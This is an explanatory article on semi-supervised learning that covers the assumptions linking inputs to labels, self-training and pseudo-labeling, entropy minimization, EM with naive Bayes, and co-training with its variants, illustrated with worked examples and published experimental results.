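# Consistency regularization, co-training and pseudo-labeling in semi-supervised learning

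## What can unlabeled examples tell a learner?

Semi-supervised learning is a branch of machine learning that trains a predictor on a small set of examples with known answers and a larger set without them. It sits between supervised learning, where every training example has an answer, and unsupervised learning, where none does and the aim is to find structure such as groups. For example, a program that sorts photographs by the animal in them might have 100 photographs that a person has sorted and 100,000 that nobody has. Researchers hope that training on both sets will make the program more accurate than training on the 100 alone.

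*Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* (2006), the opening chapter of a textbook edited by Olivier Chapelle and colleagues, traces learning from unlabeled examples to papers of the 1960s in which a model labeled new examples and then trained on its own labels. Interest grew in the 1970s, and again in the 1990s, mostly because of problems in text classification and natural language. Many later methods train a model to agree with its own confident predictions, with a second model that receives different information about the same example, or with itself after a slight change to the input. Whether such agreement indicates that predictions are correct depends on the data and on the assumptions made about them.

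### Probabilities, confidence and loss

An input, written x, is whatever the predictor receives, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a web page. Its label, y, is the correct answer. When the answer comes from a fixed list of classes, the predictor is a classifier, and most modern classifiers output a probability for every class. Given a photograph, a two-class classifier might output 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog". The probabilities sum to 1, and the largest, here 0.9, is the classifier's confidence.

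Training also needs a number for how bad a prediction is, called the loss. The usual choice for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the correct class:

cross-entropy = −log p(correct class)

The loss is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, if the photograph shows a cat, and −log 0.1, or about 2.30, if it shows a dog. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to lower the average loss over the labeled examples. When the target is a set of probabilities q, the loss is −Σ qₖ log pₖ, summed over the classes k.

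Entropy looks similar and measures something else, namely how evenly a prediction spreads over the classes:

entropy = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

The entropy of a two-class prediction is 0.69 for an even split, 0.33 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.06 for probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Calculating entropy doesn't require a label, so it can be used on unlabeled photographs. This makes it useful here but also risky, because a low-entropy prediction can be wrong. If a classifier assigns "cat" a probability of 0.99 for a picture of a dog, the prediction has an entropy of 0.06 and a cross-entropy of 4.61.

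Deep-learning methods in this field mostly fit one template, which Yang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Deep Semi-supervised Learning*, write as a single sum. In outline:

total loss = loss on labeled examples + α × loss on unlabeled examples

The weight α sets how much the unlabeled examples count. The first term is nearly always cross-entropy, and the methods differ mainly in the second term.

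### Why inputs alone do not settle the labels

A classifier has to learn p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Unlabeled examples are samples only from p(x), the distribution of the inputs themselves. A million unlabeled photographs can show which kinds of picture are common, but not which ones should be labeled "cat".

In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, Grandvalet and Bengio show that unlabeled examples have no effect on a learner that picks the classifier under which the observed labels are most probable. Each labeled example adds the logarithm of the probability of its label to the log-likelihood. An unlabeled example is known only to belong to one of the classes, so it adds the logarithm of the sum of all the class probabilities. That sum is 1 for every classifier, and log 1 is 0, so the log-likelihood stays the same however many unlabeled examples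 there are.

A Bayesian learner, who starts from prior beliefs and updates them on evidence, faces the same limit. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization*, describe an analysis by Seeger in which one set of parameters governs the inputs and an independent set governs how labels depend on inputs. Under that model, unlabeled inputs never change what the learner should believe about the labels. They also report an argument from Schölkopf and colleagues that the direction of causation matters. If the label is an illness and the inputs are its symptoms, the illness shapes p(x), so the pattern of symptoms can contain information about the illness. If the inputs are causes of the illness, how common those causes are has no bearing on what they lead to. Even then, unlabeled data can be of some use, because a classifier's average error depends on which inputs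 are common, and a learner can choose where to be accurate. But unlabeled data can help with learning p(y|x) itself only under an assumption that links it to p(x).

### Three assumptions that link inputs to labels

Under the smoothness assumption, two inputs that lie close together in a dense region should have similar outputs. Ordinary supervised learning already relies on nearby inputs having similar labels. The smoothness assumption adds the condition that the region be dense, and a learner needs unlabeled examples to find the dense regions. Two distant inputs should also share a label if a path of tightly packed examples connects them, whereas two nearer inputs with an empty stretch between them need not. Graph-based methods use this idea by treating each example as a node in a network, connecting similar examples, and spreading labels along the connections from the few labeled nodes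 to the rest.

The low-density assumption is that the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another, should run through regions where examples are sparse. *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* illustrates this with handwritten digits. An input exactly on the boundary between 0 and 1 would probably be a very elongated zero, which people rarely write. The same chapter treats the low-density assumption as a restatement of the cluster assumption, that examples in one cluster usually belong to one class, and treats the cluster assumption as a special case of smoothness. The restatement is useful because it suggests different algorithms. A transductive support vector machine maximizes the empty margin around the boundary, counting unlabeled points as well as labeled ones. Entropy minimization penalizes uncertain predictions, and since a classifier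 is uncertain near its boundary, the penalty favors boundaries with few examples nearby.

Pseudo-labeling, which trains a model on labels produced by that model or another, also relies on the assumption that the classes form well-separated clusters, because confident predictions tend to be right when they do. Consistency regularization, which penalizes a model for changing its prediction when its input changes slightly, relies on the same assumption. *An Overview of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Ouali, Hudelot and Tami, 2020) explains that if sparse regions separate the classes, a small perturbation is unlikely to move an example from one class into another. Consistency regularization could also be classed under the smoothness assumption, and the two assumptions are not sharply distinct.

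The multi-view assumption is that each example has two separate descriptions, either of which is enough to determine the label. It needs no notion of distance between examples, and Mey and Loog single it out as the notable exception among assumptions that are otherwise versions of one another. In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) applied it to web pages, where one view is the text on the page and the other is the text of links that point to it. The phrase "research interests" on a page suggests a faculty member's home page, and so does a link reading "my advisor". Co-training, the method they built on this assumption, trains one model per view and uses each model to label examples for the other.

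Under this assumption, an unlabeled page can help a learner eliminate pairs of candidate rules, one for page text and one for link text. If the two rules give different answers on a page, at least one of them is wrong, so the learner can discard the pair without knowing what the page is. The learner still needs labels to rule out a pair that gives every page the opposite of its true label, or one that calls everything a faculty page, because the two rules in such pairs always agree.

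Blum's (2018) lecture slides, *Semi-Supervised Learning*, describe the various approaches within one framework. Each approach starts from a belief about how the right rule relates to the data, for instance that it leaves a wide margin or that it gives matching answers on two views of an example. Unlabeled examples are enough to check how well a candidate rule fits that belief. The learner can therefore rank the candidates, or discard most of them, and use its few labels to choose among those that remain.

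### Two clusters, two tasks

A small example shows how unlabeled points can help or mislead a learner. Points in a plane form two clusters of equal size. From left to right, one cluster spreads evenly from 0 to 4 and the other from 6 to 10, and a horizontal midline cuts each in half. The learner has two labeled points. The one at 0.5, just above the midline, belongs to class A, and the one at 6.5, just below it, belongs to class B.

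Suppose first that the left cluster is class A and the right cluster is class B. With only the two labeled points, a learner has no better option than to put the boundary halfway between them, at about 3.5. The last eighth of the left cluster then falls on the wrong side, so about 6% of all points get the wrong label. Adding a few hundred unlabeled points reveals the gap between 4 and 6. A learner that uses the low-density assumption then moves the boundary to 5 and needs the two labels only to identify which cluster is which class, so the errors disappear.

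Now the points stay where they are, but the task changes so that class A is everything above the midline and class B everything below. The two labeled points keep their labels, so the learner receives the same data as before, draws the same boundary at 5, and gets half of all points wrong. The boundary at 3.5 would have done no better, because two labels are too few to reveal the new task. With a few dozen labels scattered over both clusters, a learner that uses labels alone would draw a boundary close to the midline, but one that kept assigning each cluster a single class would still get half of all points wrong, however many unlabeled points it had.

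Grandvalet and Bengio ran such an experiment, with two clusters in 50 dimensions. When the clusters matched the classes, their entropy-minimizing classifier, trained with 50 labels, improved from 10.8% error with 50 unlabeled examples to 8.3% with 1,500. They then redefined the labels so that the true boundary passed through the middle of each cluster. A mixture model, which fits one bell-shaped cluster to each class, got steadily worse as unlabeled examples were added, even though it started from favorable parameter values. The entropy-minimizing classifier did about as well as one trained on the labels alone. They had tuned the weight on its entropy term by cross-validation, which measures accuracy on labeled examples held back from training. This set the weight close to zero, so the unlabeled examples had little influence on the classifier.

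When Grandvalet and Bengio tested a graph-based method on the redefined labels, its error stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. The fact that the new classes cut across the clusters explains only part of that error, because the method already had an error rate of 21% to 30% when classes and clusters matched. They acknowledge that data filling all 50 dimensions are extremely unfavorable to methods that depend on close neighbors.

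Classes in real data can also cut across clusters. Zhu's *Semi-Supervised Learning Tutorial* (2007) gives the example of a collection of documents that can be sorted by topic or by genre, where a grouping that suits one task may mislead on the other. Grandvalet and Bengio found a similar problem when classifying 375 photographs of faces by seven expressions. A graph-based method got 63.8% of them wrong, compared with 53.6% for a classifier that ignored the unlabeled photographs and 52.0% for entropy minimization. They suggest this was probably because the collection held several pictures of each person, so a picture's nearest neighbors tended to show the same face rather than the same expression. The unlabeled photographs could not have shown which grouping the task required. Later theoretical work gives conditions under which unlabeled data help or hurt.

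### Why labels are scarce

People run these risks because labels take so much more work to get than inputs. When Blum and Mitchell wrote in 1998, a program could already gather pages with little effort from a web of hundreds of millions, but a person had to read each page to label its type. Some labels take far longer. Zhu cites the Switchboard collection of telephone conversations, where annotating one hour of speech took 400 hours, and a Chinese treebank, a set of sentences with their grammatical structure marked, where 4,000 sentences took two years. Finding a protein's three-dimensional structure or function could take years of laboratory work, while laboratories could collect sequences at industrial speed.

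The shortage of labeled data became a problem for deep learning in image recognition, where neural networks did well when they had very large labeled collections such as ImageNet. Such collections take a great deal of money and time to build. In medicine, several experts may have to study each case to label it. But the shortage is easy to exaggerate, and Zhu told his audience that for some tasks, labeling a thousand or more examples is not that hard.

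Language models have added tasks for which labels are hard to get right as well as expensive. A model can produce any number of long proofs, large programs and research summaries, each of which is an unlabeled example until someone judges whether it is correct. A reviewer may need days to judge one and may still approve a wrong answer. Hiring more reviewers of the same ability may not help, since they may all miss the same error.

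## How can a model learn from its own predictions?

When labels are scarce, a model can produce more of them through self-training. A classifier trains on the labeled examples and then predicts a class for each unlabeled one. Predictions above a chosen confidence threshold become pseudo-labels, and those examples join the training set. A new classifier trains on the larger set and predicts classes for the remaining examples. The process repeats until every example has a label or no remaining prediction is confident enough.

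In *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines*, Scudder (1965) analyzed an early relative of this loop, a machine for detecting a fixed but unknown pattern that occurs at random times. The machine converged to the best possible detector when someone supplied the correct answers. It did not converge to that detector when it used its own output instead, but Scudder concluded that it would perform almost as well in any practical case.

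Choosing the confidence threshold takes most of the judgment in self-training. A high threshold keeps out wrong labels, but it relies on confidence scores from a model trained on very few examples. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, point out that the best threshold may also change from round to round. Some methods therefore accept the most confident share of predictions and increase that share each round, for instance from the top 20% to the top 40% and eventually to all of them. For classifiers that combine many votes, one can calculate an upper bound on the error rate among the accepted predictions and choose the threshold that minimizes it.

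### Two meanings of "plant"

*Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* (Yarowsky, 1995) used self-training to work out which meaning an ambiguous word has in a sentence. One example was "plant", which can mean a living thing or a factory. Yarowsky collected 7,538 uses of the word and chose one seed word for each meaning. He labeled the 82 uses that occurred with "life" as "living" and the 106 that occurred with "manufacturing" as "factory", which left 7,350 uses (98%) unlabeled.

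The classifier was a decision list, a ranked list of clues such as a particular word next to "plant" or a few words away. The rank of a clue depends on how strongly it favors one meaning:

strength of a clue = log [ p(living | clue) / p(factory | clue) ]

The program classifies each sentence using only the highest-ranked clue in it. The list trained on the seed examples already included new clues, such as "animal" for the living sense of "plant" and "equipment" for the factory sense. The program used these clues to label sentences that contained neither seed word, and then found more clues in those sentences. By the last round, "plant growth" and a nearby "car" ranked near the top, and the seed words no longer did.

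Yarowsky also used the fact that a word rarely changes its meaning within a document. In a hand-labeled collection, repeated uses in one document shared a meaning 99.8% of the time, though only about half of all uses were in a document that repeated the word. His algorithm could therefore copy a label from one use to the others in the same document, or replace a doubtful label with the majority one.

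The program could correct early mistakes. If new evidence pushed an example's probability below the threshold, the example went back to the unlabeled pool and could later get a different label. Some strong but misleading clues could still become entrenched. To dislodge them, the program periodically widened the stretch of text it considered and randomly shifted the threshold.

Over twelve ambiguous words, the method averaged 90.6% accuracy with two seed words each and 94.8% with seeds drawn from dictionary definitions. Applying the one-meaning-per-document rule in every round raised accuracy with dictionary seeds to 96.5%. A decision list trained on hand-labeled examples reached 96.1% without the document rule, so it is fairer to compare it with self-training's best result without the rule, 95.5%. Accuracy could depend heavily on the choice of seeds. For "sake", which can mean a benefit or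 a drink, two seed words gave 59.6% and dictionary seeds gave 95.8%, while always guessing the more common meaning would give 82.8%.

### Soft labels and expectation-maximization

Yarowsky's program assigned each sentence a single meaning, which is a hard pseudo-label. A soft pseudo-label keeps the probability of each class. If a classifier gives a web page a probability of 0.7 of being a course page and 0.3 of being a student's page, the page counts as 0.7 of a course page and 0.3 of a student's page in training. Soft labels can be used without a threshold, since a doubtful example has only a weak influence on each class.

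Expectation-maximization, or EM, is a general procedure for fitting a model when part of the data is missing, and here the missing part is the labels. Nigam, McCallum and colleagues (1999), in *Text Classification from Labeled and Unlabeled Documents using EM*, combined it with naive Bayes, a classifier that stores how often each word occurs in each class and treats the words of a document as independent once the class is known. The classifier first trains on the labeled documents. In the expectation step it gives every unlabeled document a soft label. In the maximization step it counts the words again, weighting each document by its probability of belonging to the class:

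p(word | class) = (1 + weighted count of the word) / (vocabulary size + weighted count of all words)

The two steps alternate until the numbers settle, which usually took about ten rounds. No round can worsen the model's overall fit to the data, but the procedure may stop at a local optimum.

Unlabeled documents can affect the likelihood here because naive Bayes models a document's words as well as its label, so an unlabeled document is more probable under some model settings than others. In an example from Nigam and colleagues, the labeled documents show that "homework" indicates the class of interest. Many unlabeled documents that contain "homework" also contain "lecture", so after the recount "lecture" becomes an indicator too, and the classifier can recognize documents that contain "lecture" but not "homework".

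They observed this on web pages from computer science departments, starting from one labeled page per class. The only labeled course page described an artificial intelligence course at Dartmouth. At first, the words that best predicted a course page included "artificial", "Dartmouth" and "Prolog". After two rounds with 2,500 unlabeled pages, the list included "lecture", "homework", "due" and "exam". Accuracy had risen from 50% to 71% when the procedure converged.

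On a larger task, sorting articles into 20 newsgroups, 10,000 unlabeled articles raised accuracy from 52% to 66% with 300 labels, and from 76% to 78% with 5,500. But with 240 labeled web pages, EM lowered accuracy from 81% to 79%. Nigam and colleagues suggest that the groupings that best explained the unlabeled pages did not quite match the four page types. The unlabeled pages carried 91% of the weight in training, and when cross-validation cut their share to 5%, accuracy was 82%.

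### Lee's rising weight

Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, adapted self-training to neural networks by dropping both the rounds and the threshold. At every update of its weights, the network processes a batch of labeled images and a batch of unlabeled ones. Whichever class currently has the highest output for an unlabeled image becomes its hard pseudo-label, however slight the lead. The loss is

L = average loss on the labeled batch + α(t) × average loss on the pseudo-labeled batch

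where t counts passes through the training data. The weight α(t) is 0 for the first 100 passes, rises in a straight line to 3 at pass 600, and then stays there. An untrained network's pseudo-labels are little better than guesses, so this schedule gives the labeled images time to shape the network first. Lee warns that too high a weight disturbs learning even on the labeled images, and too low a weight wastes the unlabeled ones.

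Lee tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Pseudo-labeling reduced the error rate from 21.89% to 16.15% with 100 labels, and from 3.72% to 2.80% with 3,000 labels. However, Lee used another 1,000 labeled digits to choose settings such as the learning rate, so the 100-label result doesn't show how well the method would work for someone who had only 100 labels.

### What minimizing entropy does to a prediction

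Grandvalet and Bengio do without pseudo-labels altogether. Their method adds the entropy of the predictions on unlabeled examples to the training loss, multiplied by a weight λ. For two classes, it takes only a few lines to work out what this term does. Let p be the probability of the first class, and let z be its log-odds:

z = log [ p / (1 − p) ]

A positive z means that the first class is ahead, and a negative z that it is behind. The entropy is

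H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Differentiating with respect to p gives

dH/dp = −log p + log(1 − p) = −z

Since p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), its slope in z is dp/dz = p(1 − p). By the chain rule,

dH/dz = −z p(1 − p)

Training lowers the loss by moving z against the slope. The factor p(1 − p) is always positive, so a positive z increases and a negative z decreases.

A prediction of p = 0.6 has log-odds z = log 1.5, or 0.405, and the slope there is −0.405 × 0.6 × 0.4, or −0.097. A step of size 1 against the slope raises z to 0.503 and p to 0.623. For p = 0.4 the signs reverse, so z falls to −0.503 and p to 0.377. The predictions for two photographs that a classifier can barely tell apart thus move in opposite directions, each toward the class the classifier already favored, whether or not that class is correct. The slope is zero at exactly p = 0.5 and steepest at about p = 0.82.

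Lee describes pseudo-labeling as equivalent to entropy minimization. Both make predictions more confident, and in Lee's experiment with 600 labels, training on pseudo-labels cut the average entropy on unlabeled digits from 0.035 to 0.007. But the two differ in strength. For a two-class prediction with p above 0.5, a hard pseudo-label gives the loss −log p, whose slope in the logit z is −(1 − p). At p = 0.6 this slope is −0.4, about four times the slope of the entropy, and at p = 0.51 it is −0.49, compared with −0.01 for the entropy. Hard pseudo-labels push hardest on the least certain predictions, which is a good reason to combine them with a confidence threshold.

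A real classifier uses the same parameters for every example, so pushing one prediction also moves the predictions for similar inputs. Together, these changes tend to move the decision boundary out of dense regions. Grandvalet and Bengio add a penalty that keeps the classifier smooth, because a very flexible one could be confident at every training example and still switch classes abruptly in the small gaps between them. They also note that one form of self-training optimizes the same quantity as their method with λ fixed at 1. Starting with a smaller λ and raising it slowly, as Lee later did with α, may help training avoid poor solutions. Across 75 artificial problems, Grandvalet and Bengio's method averaged 14.1% error, compared with 14.9% for the same classifier trained only on the labeled examples. Unlabeled examples helped most when the classes overlapped little.

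### Why the loop can add anything at all

Some models learn nothing from training on their own predictions, because the pseudo-labels contain only what the model has already learned. Logistic regression, which computes the log-odds z as a weighted sum of an input's features, is one example. Suppose it trains on labeled examples until the loss reaches its minimum, gives each unlabeled example a soft pseudo-label q equal to its own prediction p, and trains again on all the examples. With q held fixed, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to z is p − q, which is zero for every unlabeled example. The total gradient from the labeled examples is also zero because their loss is already at its minimum, so the second classifier is identical to the first.

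Discarding doubtful cases changes the outcome. In the earlier example, two clusters spread from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, and the learner placed a boundary at 3.5 using two labels. If it always puts the boundary halfway between the nearest points of opposite classes and pseudo-labels every point, the boundary stays where it is, because the nearest opposites lie on either side of 3.5. If it instead keeps only points at least 1 unit from the boundary, the points between 2.5 and 4 drop out. The nearest opposites are then at 2.5 and 6, so the boundary moves to 4.25. The whole left cluster is now on the correct side, and further rounds bring the boundary close to 5. The learner has used the unlabeled points to locate the gap between the clusters, which it could not do from the two labels alone.

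Naive Bayes with EM labels every document in every round and still improves. Amini and colleagues write that pseudo-labeling everything in the first round would yield a classifier that performs the same as the original, which is true of the learner in this example. Naive Bayes differs because it can't store a separate answer for each document. It has only one frequency per word and class, so documents that mention "homework" change the frequency of "lecture", which changes the predictions for other documents. A lookup table with an independent entry for each document would only return the labels it had just stored.

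Noise during training can also change later predictions. Lee's network uses dropout, which switches off a random half of its hidden units at each update. A feature that supported a prediction at one update may be missing at the next, so the network has to fit the pseudo-label using other features. Lee did not test pseudo-labels without dropout, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on dropout. Later methods also alter the input.

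Even accurate pseudo-labels may add nothing if they cover only easy cases. In *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026) sorted photographs of the sky into seven groups by retraining only the last layers of an image network already trained on other pictures. They kept pseudo-labels with a confidence of at least 0.95, and between 94.6% and 97.7% of these were correct, depending on the number of true labels. With 100 labels, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 64.6%, but a control model trained for the same number of extra updates on the labeled images alone reached 65.0%. With larger labeled sets, the control's accuracy ranged from 0.65 percentage points above that of the pseudo-label model to 0.12 below it. The images that passed the threshold included a disproportionate number of clear skies, which the classifier already recognized,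 and few of the mixed cloud scenes that it tended to get wrong.

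## How does co-training use two views of the same example?

A classifier that trains on its own confident predictions mostly learns from examples it could already classify. Co-training uses two classifiers that receive different information, so an example that is hard for one may be easy for the other. For instance, the text of a web page might be little more than a timetable, while the text of a link to it is "CS 101 home page". A classifier that uses only link text can confidently label this page as a course page. A classifier that uses only page text can then learn from that label that timetables are a sign of course pages.

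Blum and Mitchell write each example as a pair (x₁, x₂), here the page text and the link text. Their assumption that either view is enough to determine the label means that there is a correct rule for each view, f₁ and f₂:

f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂) = correct label

Two candidate rules, one for each view, are compatible with the data if they agree on every example that can occur. Blum and Mitchell also define a degree of compatibility, which is 1 minus the probability that the rules disagree on a random example, but their theory assumes that this degree is exactly 1 for the correct rules.

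### Pages that must share a label

The data form a bipartite graph, a network with two columns of nodes and lines only between the columns. The left column has a node for each possible page text, and the right column has one for each possible link text. Each web page is a line connecting its page text to its link text. Since either view determines the label, pages that share a node must have the same label. It follows that all pages in a connected component, a group of nodes that one can travel between along the lines, have the same label.

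Suppose, for simplicity, that a single phrase stands for each text, and that there are four page phrases and four link phrases. Before the learner sees any pages, the eight phrases form eight separate groups. Six unlabeled pages then arrive one at a time, and each joins two groups:

| Page text | Link text | Groups left |
|---|---|---|
| homework | CS 101 | 7 |
| publications | my advisor | 6 |
| exams | my class | 5 |
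| biography | faculty | 4 |
| exams | CS 101 | 3 |
| biography | my advisor | 2 |

After four pages, the learner needs four labels, one for each group. This is no better than ignoring the links and labeling each page phrase separately. The fifth page connects "exams" to "homework" through "CS 101", and the sixth connects "biography" to "publications" through "my advisor". That leaves two groups, so the learner now needs only two labels.

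If the labeled pages are a random sample, some groups may receive several labels and others none. Let Pⱼ be the share of all pages that fall in component j, and let m be the number of labeled pages. The probability that the learner can't work out the label of the next random page is

Σ Pⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)ᵐ

With five labels, this is about 3% for two equal components and 99.5% for 1,000 equally common page texts with no links between them.

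Connecting the graph takes far fewer unlabeled pages than there are possible combinations of page text and link text. Blum and Mitchell consider N page texts and N link texts, each split evenly between two classes, with all combinations within a class equally likely. The number of unlabeled pages needed grows in proportion to N log N. For N = 1,000, that is on the order of 7,000 pages, out of 500,000 possible combinations.

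But this way of learning is fragile. A single faculty page with the link text "CS 101" would join the last two groups, and the learner would give every page the same label. Blum and Mitchell expect real data to contain some such inconsistent pages. Most pages also have text that no other page shares exactly. A practical method therefore needs classifiers that tolerate exceptions and generalize from individual words.

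### The algorithm and the web-page experiment

Blum and Mitchell tested such a method on 1,051 pages from the computer science departments of four universities. The task was to pick out course home pages, which made up 22% of the collection. Both classifiers used naive Bayes, one on page text and the other on link text. The algorithm starts with a few labeled pages and runs as follows:

1. Draw a pool of 75 pages at random from the unlabeled set.
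2. Train the page-text classifier and the link-text classifier on the labeled set.
3. Have the page-text classifier label four pages from the pool: the one it most confidently considers a course page, and the three it most confidently considers something else.
4. Have the link-text classifier do the same.
5. Add the newly labeled pages to the labeled set.
6. Refill the pool with eight random pages from the unlabeled set.
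7. Return to step 2, and stop after 30 rounds.

Both classifiers train on the same growing set, so each learns from its own choices as well as the other's. The ratio of one to three roughly matches the mix of pages in the collection. In earlier versions, the classifiers chose from the entire unlabeled set, which gave worse results. Blum and Mitchell suggest that a small pool forces the classifiers to choose more representative pages, since it rarely contains the few most clear-cut pages in the collection.

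They ran the experiment five times with different random splits. Each time, they held back 263 pages for testing and gave the algorithm 12 labeled pages, 3 of them course pages, which left 776 unlabeled. The average error rates were:

| Classifier | 12 labels only | Co-training |
|---|---|---|
| Page text | 12.9% | 6.2% |
| Link text | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| Combined | 11.1% | 5.0% |

The combined classifier multiplies the probabilities from the other two. Calling every page "not a course page" would give an error rate of 22%.

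Co-training roughly halved the error of the page-text classifier but barely helped the link-text one. Blum and Mitchell suggest that links contain too few words for an accurate classifier, in which case more training examples can't help much. This casts some doubt on the assumption that either view alone is enough to determine the label. They also caution that they tried only one collection and one task. They compared co-training only with training on the 12 labeled examples, so the experiment doesn't show whether using two views mattered. A single classifier that used all the words and trained on its own predictions might have done as well.

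### How a weak rule can train a strong classifier

The theorem in the same paper starts from a rule much cruder than a trained classifier. For example, the rule might label a page as a course page only if its text includes the word "handouts", even though many course pages don't include the word and some other pages do. Blum and Mitchell prove that, under two conditions, a learner can use this rule and enough unlabeled pages to train a link-text classifier to any accuracy below 100%.

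One condition is conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, the text of a page gives no further information about the text of its links. The other is that the correct link-text rule belongs to a family that can be learned from randomly mislabeled examples, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. The starting rule only has to be weakly useful, meaning that it picks out more than a negligible share of pages and that those pages are at least slightly more likely than average to be course pages.

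The proof treats the rule's output as a noisy label for the link text. Let p be the share of pages that are course pages, c the share that include "handouts", and q the share of those "handouts" pages that are course pages. Suppose p = 0.5, c = 0.2 and q = 0.7. Out of 1,000 pages, 500 are course pages and 200 include the word, of which 140 are course pages and 60 are not. The rule therefore mislabels 360 of the 500 course pages and 60 of the 500 others. In general, the two error rates are

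α = 1 − qc/p (course pages that the rule misses)

β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p) (other pages that it wrongly accepts)

which here gives α = 0.72 and β = 0.12. Adding the two formulas and simplifying gives

α + β = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p))

The sum is below 1 whenever q is greater than p, that is, whenever "handouts" makes a course page more likely. In the example, the sum is 0.84.

Conditional independence makes the rule's errors random for a learner that sees only links. Suppose that links reading "CS 101" lead only to course pages. The rule labels 28% of those pages as course pages, the same share as for course pages in general, because the link text has no bearing on which of them include "handouts". If links reading "my advisor" never lead to course pages, the rule labels 12% of those pages as course pages. With enough pages, the learner can detect the difference between 28% and 12%, even though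 the rule mislabels most course pages. If α and β added up to exactly 1, the two percentages would be equal and the labels would be useless.

Standard results on learning from noisy labels assume that both classes have the same error rate and that it is below one half, so Blum and Mitchell equalize the rates by adding more noise. In this example, the learner switches each of the rule's "not a course page" labels to "course page" with a probability of 0.375. The error rate on course pages falls from 0.72 to 0.72 × 0.625, or 0.45. The error rate on other pages rises from 0.12 to 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.375, also 0.45. A learner that doesn't know α and β can try many switching probabilities and compare the resulting classifiers on separate data.

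The proof applies to a simpler procedure than the algorithm in the experiment. A rule based on one view labels every page once, and the other view's classifier trains on those labels, without selecting confident predictions or repeating the process. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect that labels from one view can train a useful classifier on the other, but it doesn't justify the details of the algorithm.

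Independence is also a strong condition. Blum and Mitchell call it a somewhat plausible starting point, since the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it. But they add that the theorem gives reason to doubt it. If independence held exactly, any course page text could occur with any course link text, so the graph would have just two components and the unlabeled pages would provide nearly all the information needed for classification. In practice, a page about a databases course is more likely than other course pages to have "databases" in the links pointing to it. Later theorists proved results under weaker conditions.

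### Does splitting the features help?

In *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training* (2000), Nigam and Ghani compared algorithms that split the features of a text with algorithms that didn't, a comparison missing from the web-page experiment. The algorithms that used a split did better when the features had a natural and independent one. Nigam and Ghani also found that an artificial split could sometimes help when there was no natural one.

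Co-EM is a variant of co-training that combines two views with the soft labels of expectation-maximization. The first view's classifier gives every unlabeled example a probability for each class, and the second view's classifier trains on all of these examples using those probabilities as labels. The second classifier then relabels every example for the first, and the two take turns until their predictions settle. Unlike co-training, co-EM can revise any label in the next round. *Active Learning with Multiple Views* (Muslea, Minton and Knoblock, 2006) describes co-EM as the closest implementation of Blum and Mitchell's theory, in which one view also labels everything for the other. *Co-EM Support Vector Learning* (Brefeld and Scheffer) reports that co-EM outperforms co-training on many problems. But co-EM needs classifiers that output probabilities and can learn from them, so researchers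 had used it only with naive Bayes until Brefeld and Scheffer adapted it to support vector machines.

The split contributed much less in another test, which Collins and Singer describe in *Unsupervised Models for Named Entity Classification*. Their program sorted names in *New York Times* articles into people, organizations and locations. One view was the spelling of the name and the other was its context, such as the word "president" in "Mr. Cooper, a vice president". The program had about 90,000 unlabeled names and, instead of labeled examples, seven seed rules, such as that a name containing "Mr." is a person and that "California" is a location.

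The program used its spelling rules to label names and learned context rules from those labels. It then used the context rules to label names and learned new spelling rules. In the first round it accepted at most five new rules of each type per class, and raised this limit by five every round. A rule also had to be right on more than 95% of the names labeled so far. By the end, 49% of the unlabeled names had a label from both sets of rules, and the two labels matched in 99.25% of those cases.

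This version of co-training classified 91.3% of test names correctly, compared with 81.3% for Yarowsky's self-training algorithm, which kept all the features together and accepted many rules in its first few rounds. Collins and Singer then slowed Yarowsky's algorithm to add rules at the same pace as theirs, but changed nothing else, so it still mixed spelling and context. Its accuracy rose to 91.2%, which means nearly all the improvement came from accepting rules slowly. The remaining gap is about one name out of the 877 in the test set that belonged to one of the three classes.

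*Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views* (Ng and Cardie, 2003) reports that self-training and a version of EM with feature selection both outperformed co-training on a language task with no natural feature split. Both were also less sensitive to their settings. Splitting features artificially is therefore risky, because each classifier has less information and their errors may not be any more independent.

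Co-training is also harder to use on larger tasks. In the web-page experiment, it added at most 240 pages to its 12 labeled ones. Many language tasks need far more examples, and because Blum and Mitchell's algorithm never withdraws a label, an early mistake keeps influencing both classifiers. In *Limitations of Co-Training for Natural Language Learning from Large Datasets*, Pierce and Cardie (2001) found that the declining quality of the machine-made labels limited further improvement on such tasks. They proposed having a person correct the labels before the classifiers train on them, which keeps the data clean but saves less human work.

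In Co-Testing, Muslea and colleagues train one classifier per view, then ask a person to label one of the unlabeled examples on which the classifiers' predictions differ. At least one classifier must be wrong about that example, so the label is sure to correct a mistake. The more common approach of asking about the least confident prediction can waste a question on an example that the classifier already had right.

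### Penalizing disagreement without assigning labels

Co-training makes two classifiers agree indirectly, by having them train on the same pseudo-labels. Co-regularization instead adds their disagreement to the training loss. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the same class, a simple version is

total loss = loss of both classifiers on labeled examples + λ × average of (p₁ − p₂)² on unlabeled examples

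where λ sets the strength of the penalty. No unlabeled example ever receives a label.

Suppose the link-text classifier gives a page a 0.9 probability of being a course page, and the page-text classifier gives it 0.6. If co-training selects this page, it adds the page to the labeled set as a definite course page, and training pushes both probabilities toward 1. Co-regularization instead penalizes the squared difference between the two probabilities, here 0.3², or 0.09, which pulls the 0.9 down as strongly as it pulls the 0.6 up. If both classifiers gave 0.6, the penalty would be zero and would not change either probability, whereas a pseudo-label would still push both toward 1.

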